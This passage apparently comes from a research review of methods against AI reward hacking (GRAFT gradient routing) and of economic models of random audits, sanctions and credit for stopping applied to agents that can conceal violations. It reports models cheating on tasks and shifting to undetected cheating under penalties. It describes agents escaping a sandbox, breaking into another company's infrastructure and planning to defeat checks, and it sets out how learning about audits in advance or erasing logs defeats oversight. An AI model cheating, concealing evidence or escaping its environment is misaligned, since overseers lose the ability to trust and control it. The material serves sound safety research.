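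The penalty changed the model's behavior, pushing it from one disallowed method to another, whereas most of the experiments on training pressure found changes only in what models wrote. The new method was as forbidden as the old one, so it was not a proxy, but critics of inspection worry about this kind of shift. The penalty, rather than the monitoring, appears to have caused the shift. GRAFT used the same monitor without a penalty, and the undetected kinds of cheating never became more common. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had no reason to discover them because the detected kind already earned full reward.

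Ward and colleagues also tried a version of the method on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model trained on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When the researchers later gave the model 99 new tasks and explicitly told it to cheat, it never did, whereas a model trained only on honest recordings cheated about 30% of the time. They note that ignoring such an instruction is not always desirable. Without the instruction, most methods produced so little cheating that the test could not distinguish between them.

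GRAFT is meant to handle cheating that the monitor misses, but this is where it is least reliable. A missed attempt still earns full reward and updates both sets of parameters. The method therefore works only if missed attempts are rare in training, or if they resemble detected cheating closely enough that most of the learning happens in the forget set. Ward and colleagues accept that it can fail otherwise. Their best evidence against this concern is the test with the larger model, where the method worked even though the labels missed four-fifths of the cheating. But the researchers randomly chose which recordings to label, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating repeatedly.

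The evidence has other limits. All the monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, not language models. Ward and colleagues also picked settings in which penalties were sure to backfire, so the results don't show how often penalties backfire in practice. The largest model they trained by reinforcement learning had eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and each task took a single step. GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did. If a model cheats on every attempt during training, it also has no honest attempts to learn from.

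Developers also need examples of cheating that they can label. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to sort the updates without labels, which suppressed about 63% of the cheating. A model can still cheat while it is being trained with GRAFT, and Qwen3-8B did so in up to 38% of its attempts at the puzzles. Cheating on a puzzle does little harm, but cheating could do a lot of harm if the model had access to real computer systems.

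### Random audits of an agent that can hide

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their restricted network and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of them had already obtained the test answers by unauthorised means. They kept attacking because they expected someone to check how they had got the answers and looked for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses the incident to examine when random audits can deter an agent that can hide what it does.

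Economists usually assume that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. A severe enough punishment could then make up for rare inspections. This has limits with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, and employees want compensation for the risk of being fined unfairly. The provider of an AI agent writes the agent's objective and can make the punishment as large as it likes. But the provider still has to rely on evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

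In Gans and Holden's model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it chooses the unauthorised one, how much effort to spend hiding it. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of more frequent audits. Suppose half the agents would gain 2.5 from a violation, half would gain 8, and the sanction is 10. An audit finds an open violation 80% of the time and a hidden one 20% of the time, but hiding a violation reduces the agent's payoff by 2.

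| | Audits 25% of the time | Audits 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3 |
| Agents that would gain 2.5 | Violate openly | Comply |
| Agents that would gain 8 | Violate openly | Violate and hide it |
| Chance of catching a violator | 20% | 10% |

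Doubling the audits halves the number of violations, but the remaining violators start hiding, so the chance of catching each one also halves. Among 100 agents, the number caught falls from 20 to 5. A provider that saw only this number might think violations had fallen by three-quarters.

To deter the remaining agents, the provider has to make every way of violating the rule unprofitable. For each way, Gans and Holden divide the agent's net gain by the chance that an audit would still find the evidence. The largest result is the deterrence threshold, and

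audit probability needed = deterrence threshold / sanction

For an agent that would gain 8, an open violation gives 8 / 0.8 = 10 and a hidden one gives (8 − 2) / 0.2 = 30, so the threshold is the higher of the two, 30. With a sanction of 10, the provider would need an audit probability of 30 / 10 = 3, which is impossible. A sanction of 300 would lower the required probability to 10%, and a sanction of 3,000 would lower it to 1%.

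Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent, but only under three conditions. The provider must be able to raise the sanction beyond the loss of the task's reward, as in this calculation. The agent must not be able to learn before it acts whether it will be audited. Some evidence must survive any attempt by the agent to hide it.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose an agent could give up 2 units of payoff to learn whether an audit was coming, and would then violate the rule only when it was not. With an audit probability of p, the agent's expected gain would be (1 − p) × 8 − 2, which is positive when p is below 75%. The size of the sanction makes no difference because this agent never risks it. *Blindfold* (2026) found that current agent software can fail to meet this condition, though developers can fix the software.

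If the agent can destroy all the evidence for 2, it keeps a profit of 6 and no audit can find anything. The threshold is infinite, so neither a larger sanction nor more frequent audits will help. The provider can instead raise the cost of destroying evidence to at least 8, close off the ways of doing so, or give the agent a credit of 6 for stopping, which cuts the extra gain from a violation to the 2 that hiding it costs. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, suggests that companies check whether their agents can change the logs of their own actions. Nordqvist also stresses that the model's prediction is theoretical and that Gans and Holden did not test the controls in a working company.

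In the July incident, evidence of the main violation survived the observed attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden blame the other two conditions. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task. An agent facing an impossible task had no credit to lose, so trying something unauthorised was never worse than stopping. Hochberg reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The grader was also fixed in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning how it worked.

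The incident is evidence that expecting inspection can lead agents to conceal things even when they are not being inspected. As Hochberg points out, it does not show that earlier training against a monitor taught them to do so.

### Large sanctions and credit for stopping

Relying on rare audits with huge sanctions assumes that an agent weighs a sanction of 3,000 ten times as heavily as one of 300. Gans and Holden admit that a sanction written into the objective need not change how the agent ranks its options. Some training methods would remove the difference between the two sanctions. GRPO, which Ward and colleagues adapted, divides scores by their spread among attempts at the same task. If one of 16 attempts receives an enormous sanction and the others score about the same, the sanctioned attempt ends up nearly four standard deviations below the average, however large the sanction is. A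 provider could train the agent differently, but rare and extreme scores tend to make training unstable.

In Hochberg's model of penalties, adding a fine to the loss of reward makes hidden cheating more attractive relative to open cheating. The fine stops hidden cheating on impossible tasks only if it is large enough and the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than it falsely flags honest behaviour. In one example, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward. A developer can't work out the right fine from the monitor's records, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor missed.

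Credit for stopping needs no large sanction, and OpenAI has said that it will reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The obvious objection is that a model may report hard tasks as impossible to collect the credit. Hochberg's answer is to check some of the reports and pay nothing for false ones. If w is the chance that a task is impossible, r the credit and σ the share of reports the developer checks, a report is worth on average

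r × [1 − σ(1 − w)]

Suppose honest work scores 0.8 on a solvable task and nothing on an impossible one, while hidden cheating scores 0.4 on either. Reporting a task as impossible earns a credit of 0.5, unless a check finds that the task was solvable, in which case it earns nothing. If the developer checks half the reports, the agent does best to work honestly when it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is below 50%, and to report the task when it thinks that chance is above 60%. Between 50% and 60%, hidden cheating scores best. Checking only 40% of reports removes that middle range, because an unsure agent then risks less by reporting. Checking none would be too lenient, because the agent would give up even on tasks that it thought had a 60% chance of being solvable.

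The right amount of checking depends on how much the agent gains from hidden cheating, which is the hardest thing for a developer to measure. Hochberg also assumes that the checks are always accurate. That is realistic for a puzzle with a known solution, but for an open research problem, the developer may know no better than the agent whether a solution exists.
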